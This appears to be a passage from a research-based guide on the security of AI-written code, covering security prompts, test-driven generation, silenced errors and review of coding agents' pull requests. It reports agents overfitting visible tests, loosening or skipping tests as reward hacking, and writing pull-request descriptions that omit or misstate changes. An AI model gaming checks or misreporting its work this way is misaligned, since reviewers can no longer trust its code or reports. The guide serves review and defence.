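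A specification helps only with what its writer thinks to include. One participant stored the password in plaintext and, only when asked about threats afterward, correctly explained why a website should keep only a salted hash. This is why the third step of the procedure is to ask explicitly for refusals before any code is written. In the password experiments, a direct instruction to store the password securely had a much larger effect than this general request for a plan.

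### What security instructions change in model-written code

General security reminders helped older models little. *Broken by Default* (2026) added such a reminder to 50 prompts for five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average share of vulnerable programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

Newer models respond more to requests for secure code. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities, with descriptions that never mention security. They then reran four agents with an added sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

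Other experiments gave models more specific information. Zhao and colleagues started from a prompt containing a general reminder, then either had the agent pick the likely weaknesses from a list or told it the exact weakness that the security tests would check for. Farinha used software that selects requirements from Farinha's own security manual and has access to the task description but not the tests.

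| Experiment | Model | Added to the prompt | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | General reminder | 89% → 88% | 25% → 46% | 72% → 47% |
| Wu and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | General reminder | 87% → 88% | 21% → 38% | 76% → 56% |
| Wu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General reminder | 74% → 70% | 18% → 19% | 76% → 73% |
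| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Weaknesses the agent chose | 57% → 50% | 12% → 15% | 79% → 71% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | The exact weakness | 57% → 55% | 12% → 15% | 79% → 73% |
| Farinha, 59 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | Selected requirements | 42% → 34% | 20% → 31% | 52% → 10% |
| Farinha, 28 applications | Claude Opus 4.5 | Selected requirements | 93% → 75% | 61% → 64% | 35% → 14% |
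| Farinha, 28 applications | Claude Opus 4.5 | The exact weaknesses | 93% → 96% | 61% → 82% | 35% → 15% |

Wu and colleagues found that a one-sentence security reminder can nearly double a recent model's score, which fits the earlier suggestion that newer models follow security instructions better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a clear exception, so a team should test the reminder on the model it uses.

Even with a reminder, about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions are insecure, and the failures are fairly predictable. The three models that benefited from the reminder secured about half of the tasks on memory errors and file paths when given it, but almost never secured tasks where the protection depends on a policy missing from the task description, such as which data a reply must withhold or which addresses a server must refuse to contact. The requirement has to include such rules, as it does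 for the invoices.

Warnings that named the exact weakness helped Claude Sonnet 4 write secure solutions to only about six more of 186 tasks, but they helped Claude Opus 4.5 do so for six more of 28. Most likely, the newer model could already write the protections and needed to be told which ones to include. However, the two sets of tasks were also very different, and 28 is a small sample.

Andročec's paragraph of requirements cut scanner findings by about a third, from 20 per application to 13.5, and the effect was similar for both agents. Serious findings in the agents' own code fell from 103 to 54. Most of the improvement was in general settings, such as security headers and cookie options. The paragraph also told agents to let users act "only on their own resources", but scanners rarely detect violations of that rule, so the experiment can't show whether the agents followed it.

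### Giving the tests to the model

A test specifies a requirement more exactly than a sentence does. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave models some of the functional and security tests for 31 small Python tasks and held back others that checked different inputs or forms of attack. Providing tests in advance raised the share of programs that passed all the held-back tests by an average of 19.3 percentage points. The share rose in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and fell in two. With so few tasks, none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

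Returning failed tests to the model also worked. Up to two rounds of feedback on the same first attempts turned 80 failing programs into ones that passed every test, and broke none that had already passed. Raw error logs worked about as well as a carefully structured summary.

Models can also write code that fits the visible tests too closely. When the model had seen these tests, 389 programs passed all of them, but 73 of those (18.8%) failed a held-back test. When it had not seen them, 213 programs passed them all, and only 12 of those (5.6%) failed a held-back test. More programs still passed both sets when the model saw the tests (316) than when it did not (201), but a team should keep a few test variants that the agent never sees. For the invoices, these could use other customers, or try to change or delete an invoice instead of reading it.

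Someone other than the coding agent should decide which behavior the tests must reject. In one case from Wu and colleagues, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports archives of settings files. It wrote 33 checks, and found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because an uploaded file could determine which Java classes the program created. None of the agent's checks covered this danger. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) separates test design from coding by finalizing the tests before another agent, which cannot see them, writes the code.

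*SecureVibe* (2026) offers some further evidence that an agent's own testing is not enough. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, passing the security tests correlated more strongly with writing a relevant protection (0.47) than with planning one (0.29) or testing for one (0.20). These are only correlations, and harder tasks may make all three less likely.

### Security gained by removing the function

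Deleting the invoice function would satisfy every negative test, because a page that returns no data can't leak any. Some methods for making models write safer code have done almost the same thing. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested four such methods, which retrain the model, steer its choice of words or rewrite its prompt. Earlier evaluations had usually measured security and function on separate sets of tasks, so a method could score well on security by producing useless code.

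In one example, a model had to write a function that fills a folder with files. Its original code worked but had a flaw in how it handled the folder's name. With one of the methods applied, the model wrote only the import lines and the function's first line, and security scanners found no fault with that code.

Dai and colleagues inspected 183 cases in which one model's code had changed from working but insecure to secure but broken. Depending on the method, between 60% and 92% of these programs had lost the vulnerable lines. With GPT-3.5, the method that rewrites prompts raised one scanner's security score from 64% to 73%, but the share of programs that passed all functional tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that were secure and also passed all the tests fell from 32% to 24%, so the method made the model less useful overall.

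Those models are old, and outright deletion seems to be less of a problem now. The general reminder hardly changed how often recent agents' code worked. Farinha found a milder problem with newer models, which wrote code that was too strict. One application would not start with the benchmark's 11-character secret key, and another required passwords of at least eight characters when the test used `pass1`. A customer might well prefer the stricter password rule, but it failed the test because the task never stated a minimum length. The remedy is to state the limit in the requirement and use it in the functional tests too.

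*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* builds both sides into its definition of a successful repair. The patch must block every request that exploits the reported flaw, and it must not newly refuse any legitimate request. Only one version of the invoice function meets both conditions:

| Version | Alice gets her invoice | Bob gets Alice's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes |
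| Repaired | Yes | No |
| Refuses everyone | No | No |

The last two versions would look equally good on a dashboard that shows only security results, and the first two would look equally good on one that shows only functional results.

### Example tests, property-based tests and proof

The negative test above checks one example. An agent could pass it by special-casing Bob and invoice 1041, and an honest mistake elsewhere would also escape it. A property-based test states a general rule and lets a program generate the cases:

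```ts
await fc.assert(fc.asyncProperty(
  fc.constantFrom(...customers), fc.constantFrom(...invoices),
  async (customer, invoice) => {
    const reply = await customer.session.get(`/invoices/${invoice.id}`);
    const owns = customer.accountId === invoice.accountId;
    expect(reply.status).toBe(owns ? 200 : 404);
  }));
```

The test picks random customer-invoice pairs and checks that the code returns the invoice to its owner and refuses anyone else. The version that special-cases one forbidden pair fails as soon as the test draws a different one.

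How the program picks the pairs matters. In the application with 1,000 customers and 10,000 invoices, only one pair in 1,000 is permitted. If the test drew 100 pairs from all of them, the chance of drawing no permitted pair would be

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

so a function that refuses everyone would pass nine times out of ten. A small test database with three customers solves this, since about a third of the pairs are then permitted. The same arithmetic applies to rare flaws. If only one pair in 1,000 triggers a leak, 100 draws will usually miss it, but 5,000 will find it more than 99% of the time.

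Models can write such rules, but not always good ones. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes a study by Vikram and colleagues in which the rules were often wrong or trivial, such as a rule that a function returns a value of the right type.

A formal proof covers every input, but only for the statement that someone chose to prove. A developer might turn "return an invoice by its number" into

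$$\forall u\;\forall r:\quad \text{exists}(r) \;\Rightarrow\; f(u,r)\ \text{contains invoice}\ r$$

In words, the requirement is that every logged-in user who asks for an existing invoice gets it. The original function satisfies this, so a proof checker would rightly accept the proof. The repaired function fails it, because Bob asks for an existing invoice and gets nothing. A team that trusted this proof would therefore reject the repair and keep the function that leaks invoices.

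The specification needs the security requirement as well:

$$\forall u\;\forall r:\quad f(u,r)\ \text{contains invoice}\ r \;\Leftrightarrow\; \text{permitted}(u,r)$$

The formula means that a user gets an invoice if and only if that user may see it. The left-to-right direction rules out the original function, and the right-to-left direction rules out the function that refuses everyone. The requirement still depends on the definition of $\text{permitted}$. If someone makes the same kind of mistake as with the nurses and defines it as "$u$ is a logged-in customer", the original function passes again.

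| Check | What someone has to write | What it covers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example test | One case, usually in minutes | The listed requests | Special-casing, or a refusal nobody listed |
| Property-based test | A general rule and a way to generate cases | A random sample, as large as time allows | Rare cases, or a trivial or wrong rule |
| Formal proof | A complete specification and a proof | Every input to the code in question | A missing requirement, or faults in the surrounding code |

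*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on specifying AI-written software, argues that a complete specification is often harder to write than the program, and that proven code still has to work with databases and other components that nobody has verified. A proof about the invoice function, for instance, would hold only if the login step records the right account. Coding agents are making proofs much easier to produce, but a person still has to decide what the specification should require.

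It is sensible for most teams to start with an example test for each kind of request the software must refuse, then add property-based tests for rules, such as ownership, that apply to many records. A proof is worth the effort mainly for a small piece of code that many others rely on. Amazon, for example, has used proofs in this way for Cedar, its language for writing access policies.

### Rewarding developers for security

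Besides requiring security and testing for it, a team might also try rewarding developers for it. Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Security Incentivization* with 84 students in 14 teams, who spent a semester building multiplayer Android games. Eight teams could earn bonus points for improving their results from three scanners. The other six could earn the same number for improving general code quality. Both groups received the scanner reports.

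The teams rewarded for security had a median of 0.05 scanner findings per line of code, compared with 0.08 for the others. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.034$), but not once the analysis separated the Android apps from the servers they connect to. The researchers assigned whole course sections to each reward instead of randomising the teams, so differences between instructors could have contributed to the result.

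Much of this may also have had little to do with security. One of the scanners, Detekt, mainly checks the quality of Kotlin code, and it produced 136 of the 168 findings in the two Kotlin projects of an earlier trial run. All the apps were in Kotlin, but only three of the 14 servers were, which may explain much of the gap between apps and servers. With so few teams, an uneven split of those three servers between the groups could also have affected the comparison.

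The servers' average ratio of later to earlier findings per line was 4.9 for the rewarded teams and 2.7 for the others. Rass and colleagues see this as further support, but by their own definition a ratio above 1 means that the code got worse, so the figure is, if anything, evidence against their claim. The difference was not significant.

The trial gives weak evidence that students will reduce scanner findings when their grades depend on it. Even a strong effect would not have helped with the invoice flaw, because scanners seldom find that kind of flaw. A reward for passing negative tests written by someone else would be closer to the goal, but there seems to be no trial of that yet.

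## Finding errors that were silenced instead of fixed

An error has been silenced when its message is gone but its cause remains. Removing the message takes an edit, so it usually leaves a trace in the code change, often just one line. A reviewer who knows what these lines look like can find many of them with a text search. The best-studied example is the disabled certificate check, which researchers have been finding in mobile apps since 2012.

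### Apps that accept any certificate

Encryption doesn't protect a password if the banking app is sending it straight to an attacker. TLS, the protocol behind `https` addresses (its older versions were called SSL), therefore requires the server to present a certificate. The app should check that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, and that the certificate names the server the app meant to reach. If the app skips either check, someone who controls a Wi-Fi hotspot can pose as the bank and read everything, which is called a man-in-the-middle attack.

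Developers often run into certificate errors on harmless test servers, which tend to use self-signed certificates that no authority has issued. On Android, one quick way to end the error is to replace the check with a method that does nothing:

```java
// javax.net.ssl.SSLException: Not trusted server certificate
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) { }
```

Android checks a server's certificate by calling this method, which should throw an exception if the certificate is invalid. An empty method never throws one, so the app accepts every certificate, even after release.

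Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, tested well-known programs with certificates that the programs should have refused, including a valid certificate for another domain, AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us. Chase's banking app for Android, payment libraries from Amazon and PayPal, and several online shopping carts had flaws that let an attacker intercept their connections. The Chase app still contained a call to the real check, but it came after a `return`, so it could never run. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that developers disabled the check temporarily and released the app without restoring it.

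PayPal's attempt to repair one of its libraries failed. The library had switched off both certificate checks by setting two options to `FALSE`, and in April 2012 PayPal released a version that set both to `TRUE`. But the second option took a number, and `TRUE` counted as 1, which only checked that the certificate contained some name. Checking that the name matched the server required 2, the default. Georgiev and colleagues called this interface, part of the curl library, "almost perversely bad". Stenberg (2012), curl's lead developer, replied that this one option seemed to be the only reason for the verdict. `TRUE` looks correct to a reviewer, but a test connection to a server whose certificate had the wrong name would have exposed the mistake at once.

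Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2013), in *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, asked developers how such code had come about. They contacted the 78 developers behind 82 vulnerable Android and iPhone apps, and 14 agreed to an interview. Five of the 14 had switched off the check to work with test servers and forgotten to switch it back on. Two of those five still saw no problem after the researchers explained it. Both said they had inspected their app's traffic and found it properly encrypted, which was true, but traffic going to an attacker would have been encrypted too.

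Other developers had copied code from a forum without understanding it. One said, "we just implemented the first working solution we found on the Internet". The forum threads that Fahl and colleagues examined had more than 30,000 views, and most explained how to turn the check off without mentioning the danger. Some developers had chosen deliberately, as with one app that accepted every certificate because some users had blogs with self-signed certificates and Android had no ready-made warning to show them. Others had trusted a popular library that left the check off by default. The interviews covered only 14 volunteers, so they can't show how common each reason was, but they show that carelessness was not the only one.

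Three months after developers were told about the flaw, 51 of the 78 apps still had it, 21 had been fixed, and six were no longer available. The researchers had directly helped the developers of nine of the 21 fixed apps.

Fahl and colleagues proposed replacing custom certificate code with settings, including a way to accept test certificates only on a developer's own device. Google introduced something similar with Android 7 in 2016. A developer can now leave the check in place and add the test server's certificate to a configuration file:

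```xml
<debug-overrides><trust-anchors>
  <certificates src="@raw/test_ca"/>
</trust-anchors></debug-overrides>
```

These settings cannot be active in an app published on Google Play, so forgetting to remove them does no harm. Google announced in 2016 and 2017 that its store would block apps with unsafe certificate code. For *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues tried to publish vulnerable apps, and the store caught only trivial cases. Android also still allows the old kind of custom certificate code, which can override a safe configuration file.

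Only about 7% of the 1.3 million apps in the study had their own configuration file, but 89% of those used it to lower Android's default protection. The number of apps with such a file rose sharply after Android 9 made encrypted connections the default, so many developers probably added one just to allow unencrypted connections again.

The newest count comes from Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Okara*, who had AI agents operate Android apps to look for the flaw:

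| Study | Apps | Method | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahl and colleagues, Android, 2012 | 13,500 | Code analysis | 1,074 (8%) |
| Fahl and colleagues, iPhone, 2013 | 697 | Attack on the running app | 98 (14%) |
| Oltrogge and colleagues, Android, about 2020 | 15,000 | Code analysis | 5,511 (37%) |
| Yang and colleagues, *Okara*, 2026 | 37,349 | AI agents operating the app | 8,374 (22%) |

These rates show that the problem has persisted despite more than a decade of warnings and safeguards. They don't establish a reliable trend, because the samples and methods differ and code analysis can count flawed code that an app never runs. The *Okara* study traced 41% of the vulnerabilities to third-party libraries, so many of today's developers may never have seen the error that someone else silenced.

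### Type errors in TypeScript and Python

TypeScript's `any` type turns off type checking for a value. Suppose `findInvoice` requires an account number of the type `AccountId`, and only the login step can create one. An agent that takes the account number from the web address instead will get an error. In this and the following examples, the first line is the error, and the comments mark the edit that silences it and the proper repair:

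```ts
// error TS2345: Argument of type 'string' is not assignable to parameter of type 'AccountId'.
await db.findInvoice(req.params.account as any, id);   // silenced
await db.findInvoice(res.locals.accountId, id);        // repaired
```

With the error silenced, Bob can put Alice's account number in the URL and read her invoices. The team had used the type system to enforce a security requirement, and `as any` bypassed that check.

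A suppression comment can also silence an error without fixing it. `// @ts-ignore` hides any type error on the next line. `// @ts-expect-error` does too, but it is the better choice because the compiler reports an error once there is nothing left to suppress.

In Python, the equivalent comment is `# type: ignore`. In the next example, `may_read` is an asynchronous function, so calling it returns an object that will produce the answer later. Python treats that object as true, even if the answer would have been "no". The type checker mypy has an optional check for this mistake:

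```python
# error: "may_read" returns "Coroutine[Any, Any, bool]" ... could always be true  [truthy-bool]
if may_read(user, invoice):  # type: ignore  # silenced
if await may_read(user, invoice):            # repaired
```

In the silenced version, the permission check lets every user through. A test in which Alice reads her own invoice still passes, and a reviewer skimming the code sees a permission check in the expected place.

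### Unsafe blocks and unwrap calls in Rust

Rust's compiler rejects code that could use memory after the program has given it back. In this example, a program keeps a reference to the first session in a list and then adds another session:

```rust
// error[E0502]: cannot borrow `sessions` as mutable because it is also borrowed as immutable
let first = unsafe { &*sessions.as_ptr() };   // silenced
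let first = sessions[0].clone();              // repaired
```

Adding a session can move the whole list to a different part of memory. The silenced version would then keep reading the old location, which might now contain something else, possibly data an attacker sent. The repaired version copies the session first.

A call to `unwrap` is usually less dangerous. Rust functions that can fail return a result holding either a value or an error, and the compiler won't let a program use the result as if it were the value. `unwrap` extracts the value but makes the program panic, which means stop abruptly, if there is an error instead:

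```rust
// error[E0308]: mismatched types: expected `u64`, found `Result<u64, ParseIntError>`
let id: u64 = text.parse::<u64>().unwrap();                    // silenced
let id: u64 = text.parse::<u64>().map_err(|_| BadRequest)?;    // repaired
```

Anyone who sends `abc` as an invoice number can trigger the panic, which ends that request and, in some programs, stops the whole server. The repaired version rejects the bad number and keeps running. In a test or a small script, stopping abruptly may be acceptable.

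### Exceptions, permissions, libraries and tests

An empty exception handler catches an error and does nothing with it. Suppose `check_owner` raises an exception when a user doesn't own an invoice, but also crashes on some old invoices that have no account recorded:

```python
# KeyError: 'account_id'
try: check_owner(user, invoice)
except Exception: pass                  # silenced
except Exception: return not_found()    # repaired
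```

The silenced version prevents the crash, but it also discards the exception that was supposed to stop Bob, so anyone can read any invoice. The repaired version refuses the request whenever the check fails or can't finish. The team should still correct the old records, because their owners are now locked out.

Access errors from a cloud service invite a similar shortcut. Here the invoice page can't read a file in Amazon's storage service, so someone edits the policy that lists what the page may do:

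```text
AccessDenied: not authorized to perform: s3:GetObject
"Action": "s3:*",         "Resource": "*"                           (silenced)
"Action": "s3:GetObject", "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoices/*"     (repaired)
```

Both versions let the page show its invoice, but the first also lets an attacker who takes over the page read, change or delete every other file that the account stores there. Even the narrow permission may be wrong if the page had no reason to read that file, so the reviewer should ask why it made the request. The reviewer should ask the same question about `chmod 777`, which lets every user of a computer change a file, and about `GRANT ALL` in a database.

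An import error can lead someone to replace a strong library with a weak built-in function, as it did for the students who dropped bcrypt:

```python
# ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'bcrypt'
stored = hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()         # silenced
stored = bcrypt.hashpw(password.encode(), bcrypt.gensalt())    # repaired, with bcrypt installed
```

The silenced version stores a fast, unsalted hash, so a thief can guess passwords quickly. If the team can't install anything, Python's built-in `hashlib.scrypt` would be a reasonable choice.

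Finally, someone can weaken the test instead of repairing the code, which is also a common form of reward hacking. When the negative test from the previous section fails on the original invoice function, a small edit makes it pass:

```ts
// Expected: 404   Received: 200
expect([200, 404]).toContain(reply.status);   // silenced
expect(reply.status).toBe(404);               // repaired, together with the invoice function
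```

The loosened test passes whether the code refuses the request or leaks the invoice. Deleting the test or marking it with `.skip` has the same effect. When the test is out of date, the written requirement should change in the same pull request, with approval from whoever decides who may see an invoice.

### How common silenced errors are

The most direct estimate is still Deng and colleagues' figure of 8% of the vulnerabilities in vibe-coded applications. *From Logic to Toolchains* (Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner, 2026) classified 633 bugs, including non-security bugs, from 16 TypeScript projects. Of these, 75 (12%) were type errors, a category that includes both ordinary wrong annotations and the use of `as any` to bypass a check. Only five involved missing or badly written error handling. That number is probably too low, because an empty exception handler removes the message that would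 have led someone to report the bug.

None of these figures shows whether agents silence errors more often than people do. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compares the purposes of 213 pull requests written with agents and 221 written by people. Testing was a purpose of 18.8% of the agents' pull requests and 4.5% of the human ones. Restructuring code was a purpose of 24.9% and 14.9%, respectively. Reviewers of agents' work will therefore have more test changes to read, though most may well be improvements. One agent's pull request corrected HTTP errors that the code had ignored and extended the project's automatic style checks.

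### When a suppression is right

AgenticTyper (Pohle, 2026), a system that adds type checking to old JavaScript programs, uses suppressions sensibly. Pohle ran it on two company projects with 81,000 lines of code, in which TypeScript's compiler had reported 633 type errors (the match with Tang and colleagues' number is a coincidence). The system's agents add type annotations but may not change what the program does. After every edit, the system converts the code back to plain JavaScript and compares it with the original, so a change in behaviour shows up immediately.

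When the agents can't clear an error under this rule, they add a `@ts-expect-error` comment. If they suspect a bug, the comment marks it for human review, and if the code is valid but hard to express in types, the comment explains why. Comments in this style might read:

```ts
// @ts-expect-error BUG? accountId may be undefined here. Needs human review.
// @ts-expect-error Valid: this comparison converts the text to a number on purpose.
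```

Pohle reports that AgenticTyper resolved all 633 errors in 20 minutes for $25, work that had previously taken an experienced developer a full day. That count includes errors the agents suppressed rather than fixed. They added about 409 suppressions, 26 of which were avoidable. In some of the avoidable cases, they suppressed an error everywhere it appeared instead of once at its source. Suppressing errors was still reasonable here, because it gave people a list to work through, and an agent that quietly changed the code to fix a suspected bug could have broken something the company relied on. The evaluation doesn't show how many of the suspected bugs were real.

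Unsafe Rust also has many legitimate uses. Evans, Campbell and Soffa (2020), in *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?*, found the `unsafe` keyword in 29% of Rust libraries. Of the 20 developers they asked for their reasons, 11 cited performance, eight said that safe Rust was too restrictive, and only two said they had needed it to make the code compile.

McCormack, Dougan and colleagues (2024), in *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust*, surveyed 160 developers and interviewed 19. In the survey, 70% used unsafe code to call functions in other languages, which the Rust compiler can't check. Asked why they used unsafe code, 77% said they knew of no safe alternative, 47% said it was faster or used less memory, and 18% said it was easier. The survey listed only these three reasons and "other", so it was poorly suited to finding developers who just wanted to silence an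 error.

Some of the stated reasons may also be mistaken. Among the developers who used unsafe code for performance, 36% measured the difference only sometimes or never. Of those who saw no alternative, only 65% were certain at least most of the time that a safe version was impossible. One interviewee overrode the compiler's limit on how long some font data would remain valid, because the data lasted as long as the program. That may have been correct, but it would become wrong if the font library ever released the data earlier.

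A reviewer can reasonably accept a suppression that covers as little code as possible and has a specific, checkable reason. For unsafe Rust, the reason should state what must be true for the code to be safe and what ensures it. "Needed for performance" should come with a measurement. "Fixes build" doesn't justify a suppression, because silencing any build error has that effect.

### A search to run on a change

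1. Read every changed line in the tests, especially deleted lines.
2. Read every change to settings, permissions and the list of libraries.
3. Search the added lines for the edits described above.
4. Undo each suspicious edit and run the build or test again to see the original error.
5. Decide whether the error pointed to a real problem, and ask for a repair or a written reason.
6. If the change affects network connections, connect to a server whose certificate has the wrong name. The connection must fail.

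The reviewer should check tests first, because a loosened test can hide any of the other problems. Settings come next, because one line can silence errors across a whole project. For example, setting `"strict": false` in a TypeScript project turns off a group of checks without changing any of the affected files. The reviewer should also look for exceptions to a rule, as well as the rule itself. Evans and colleagues found a Rust library that switched on a rule against unsafe code and then overrode it for individual functions.

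These commands cover the first and third steps for a change based on a branch called `main`:

```sh
git diff main...HEAD -- '*test*' '*spec*'
git diff main...HEAD | grep -nE '^\+.*(verify ?= ?False|rejectUnauthorized|VERIFYPEER|VERIFYHOST)'
git diff main...HEAD | grep -nE '^\+.*(TrustManager|HostnameVerifier|checkServerTrusted)'
git diff main...HEAD | grep -nE '^\+.*(\bany\b|@ts-|type: ?ignore|\bunsafe\b|unwrap\()'
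git diff main...HEAD | grep -nE '^\+.*(except|catch|chmod|GRANT|"\*"|sha256|md5)'
```

Y-Security's *0x05g Testing Network Communication*, a guide to testing Android apps, also recommends searching for `TrustManager` and `HostnameVerifier`. The commands will find plenty of harmless lines, including comments containing the word "any". The fourth step sorts these out fairly quickly, because removing a suppression makes the compiler print the message the author saw. If removing it produces no error, the suppression can be deleted.

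The search misses problems that leave nothing suspicious in the change. A new library may disable its certificate check internally, so the sixth step tests a real connection. The type `any` can also come from a library's own definitions. The invoice function resembles code written for Express, a web framework that gives everything in `res.locals` this type unless the team declares a stricter one. If a developer or agent tried bcrypt and dropped it before saving the first version, the pull request shows only the weaker function. A record of the agent's session, if the team keeps one, would show the import error.

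The search also misses the flaw in the original invoice function. The function never had a comparison of accounts to remove, and its absence caused no compiler error to silence. A test in which Bob requests Alice's invoice would still expose the flaw, if someone has written one.

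## Dividing the review among people, scanners and AI reviewers

People should spend most of their review time on changes that affect who can see or do what, and leave known flaw patterns to scanners. Human reviewers often miss planted flaws when they haven't been asked about security, but they may be the only ones who know that an invoice belongs to one account. AI reviewers can do some of both jobs, though they raise false alarms and may miss the same flaws as the agent that wrote the code.

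### How often people find planted flaws

Braz and colleagues ran two experiments in which developers reviewed a Java change without knowing that it contained a vulnerability. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 52 of 80 developers (65%) found an SQL injection flaw, but only 14 of another 66 (21%) found that the code failed to check a quantity supplied by the user. Both flaws come from trusting input, but only SQL injection is a textbook example.

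The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability and asked them to look again. This helped 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity, which suggests that a warning works best for people who already know what the flaw looks like.

In *Less is More* (2022), 150 developers reviewed 160 lines of code that register users for a web service. The code hashed passwords with MD5, and after a database error it wrote the user's email address and plaintext password to a log:

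| What the reviewers received | Reviewers | Found MD5 | Found the logged password |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 21% | 3% |
| An instruction to focus on security | 41 | 61% | 46% |
| A security checklist with 22 items | 35 | 57% | 46% |
| A security checklist with only the seven relevant items | 41 | 68% | 46% |

The instruction roughly tripled the share of reviewers who noticed MD5, much as one sentence changed the results of the password experiments. The checklists added little or nothing, although both covered these two flaws. Their main benefit may be to remind people about security, which a sentence does with less effort.

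Even with a reminder, more than half of the reviewers missed the logged password. Ordinary reviewers may do worse, because 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment never finished it, and those who did were probably more patient than average. In an older experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced reviewers did not necessarily do better. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

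Reviewers probably describe their own habits too favourably. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 practitioners. Nine mentioned security when asked what they look for in a review. When asked specifically about security, 111 said they always consider it.

A team can apply these results by putting a question in the pull request, such as "Whose invoices can this code return?" It should also use a text search to find MD5 instead of relying on people to notice it. The search finds the name every time, while 26 of the 33 reviewers without a reminder missed it.

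### How people review agents' pull requests

The main evidence on ordinary review work comes from AIDev, a collection of pull requests that five coding agents opened in public projects, mostly in 2025. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found 1,293 security-related requests among 33,596. Of the requests that reached a decision, maintainers merged 61.5% of the security-related ones and 77.3% of the others. The median time to a decision was 3.9 hours for security-related requests and about seven minutes for the others.

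Siddiq and colleagues see this as closer scrutiny of security changes, but a simpler explanation for most of the gap in merging is that the security-related requests touched about twice as many files and had much longer descriptions. Among requests with short or medium-length descriptions, maintainers merged security-related and other changes about equally often. A gap remained only among requests with long descriptions, where maintainers merged 53.4% of the security-related ones and 60.2% of the others.

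The mix of agents matters too. OpenAI's Codex opened about two thirds of all the pull requests but only about a fifth of the security-related ones, and maintainers merged roughly 86% of its requests in both groups. The median decision on its ordinary requests took about a minute. That is too little time to review much code, so either nobody read these changes or the developer had already read them in Codex's own interface.

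Scanner warnings seem to have had little influence on what maintainers merged. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, selected 675 security-related pull requests from the same collection and ran Semgrep on the code before and after each change. They found that 104 requests (15.4%) added at least one warning. Adding up their counts for each agent shows that 51 of the 354 merged requests (14%) added a warning, compared with 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%).

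Some maintainers may have seen the warnings and correctly dismissed them. More than a third of the warnings concerned slow regular expressions (patterns for matching text), which are often harmless unless an attacker can choose the text. But if reviewers had been filtering out changes with real new flaws, the two groups should probably have differed at least somewhat.

A hurried reviewer may also read a pull request's description instead of its code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored how well the description matched the change in 23,247 pull requests and found a poor match in 406 (1.7%). The true share is probably higher, because their score missed nearly half of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample. In 45.4% of the 432 full or partial mismatches they classified by hand, the description included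 changes that the code did not contain, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes.

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the 406 poorly described requests and 80.0% of the rest. The low average is a misleading sign that they notice most mismatches, because GitHub Copilot opened 234 of the 406, some of which may have been unfinished drafts, and maintainers merged only eight of those. They merged 107 of the 172 requests from the other four agents (62%). An omitted change is the more dangerous kind of mismatch for security, because a reviewer who trusts the description won't look for it. It is therefore safer to read the code before the description.

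Agents' merged code also needs fixing more often than people's. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that a later pull request fixed a fault in 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). These figures cover all kinds of bugs and leave out vulnerabilities nobody has noticed yet.

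People seem to be reviewing agents' work more often than before. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that over half of agents' merged requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, which is also the usual rate for requests written by people.

In 40.1% of agents' requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for people's requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues note that agents' code gets either more or less independent review than human code, depending on whether this developer counts as a reviewer. The developer didn't write the code but chose the task and wants it finished, so a team should treat that person as the author for security purposes.

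### More code than people can read

Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports, based on a securities filing by Anthropic, that the company's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

A small example shows what happens to review at much lower rates of growth. Suppose a team of ten engineers wrote 1,000 lines a day in 2024. Each engineer can spend an hour a day on review and reads 200 lines an hour, so the team can review 2,000 lines a day. With agents, it now writes 3,000. If $a$ lines arrive each day and the team can review $c$, the backlog after $t$ days and the wait for a new change are

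$$\text{backlog}=(a-c)\,t,\qquad \text{wait}=\frac{(a-c)\,t}{c}$$

After 20 working days, the backlog is 20,000 lines, and a new change waits ten days for review. If output instead rose 45-fold, to 45,000 lines a day, reading everything would take 225 hours a day, or 22.5 hours for each engineer.

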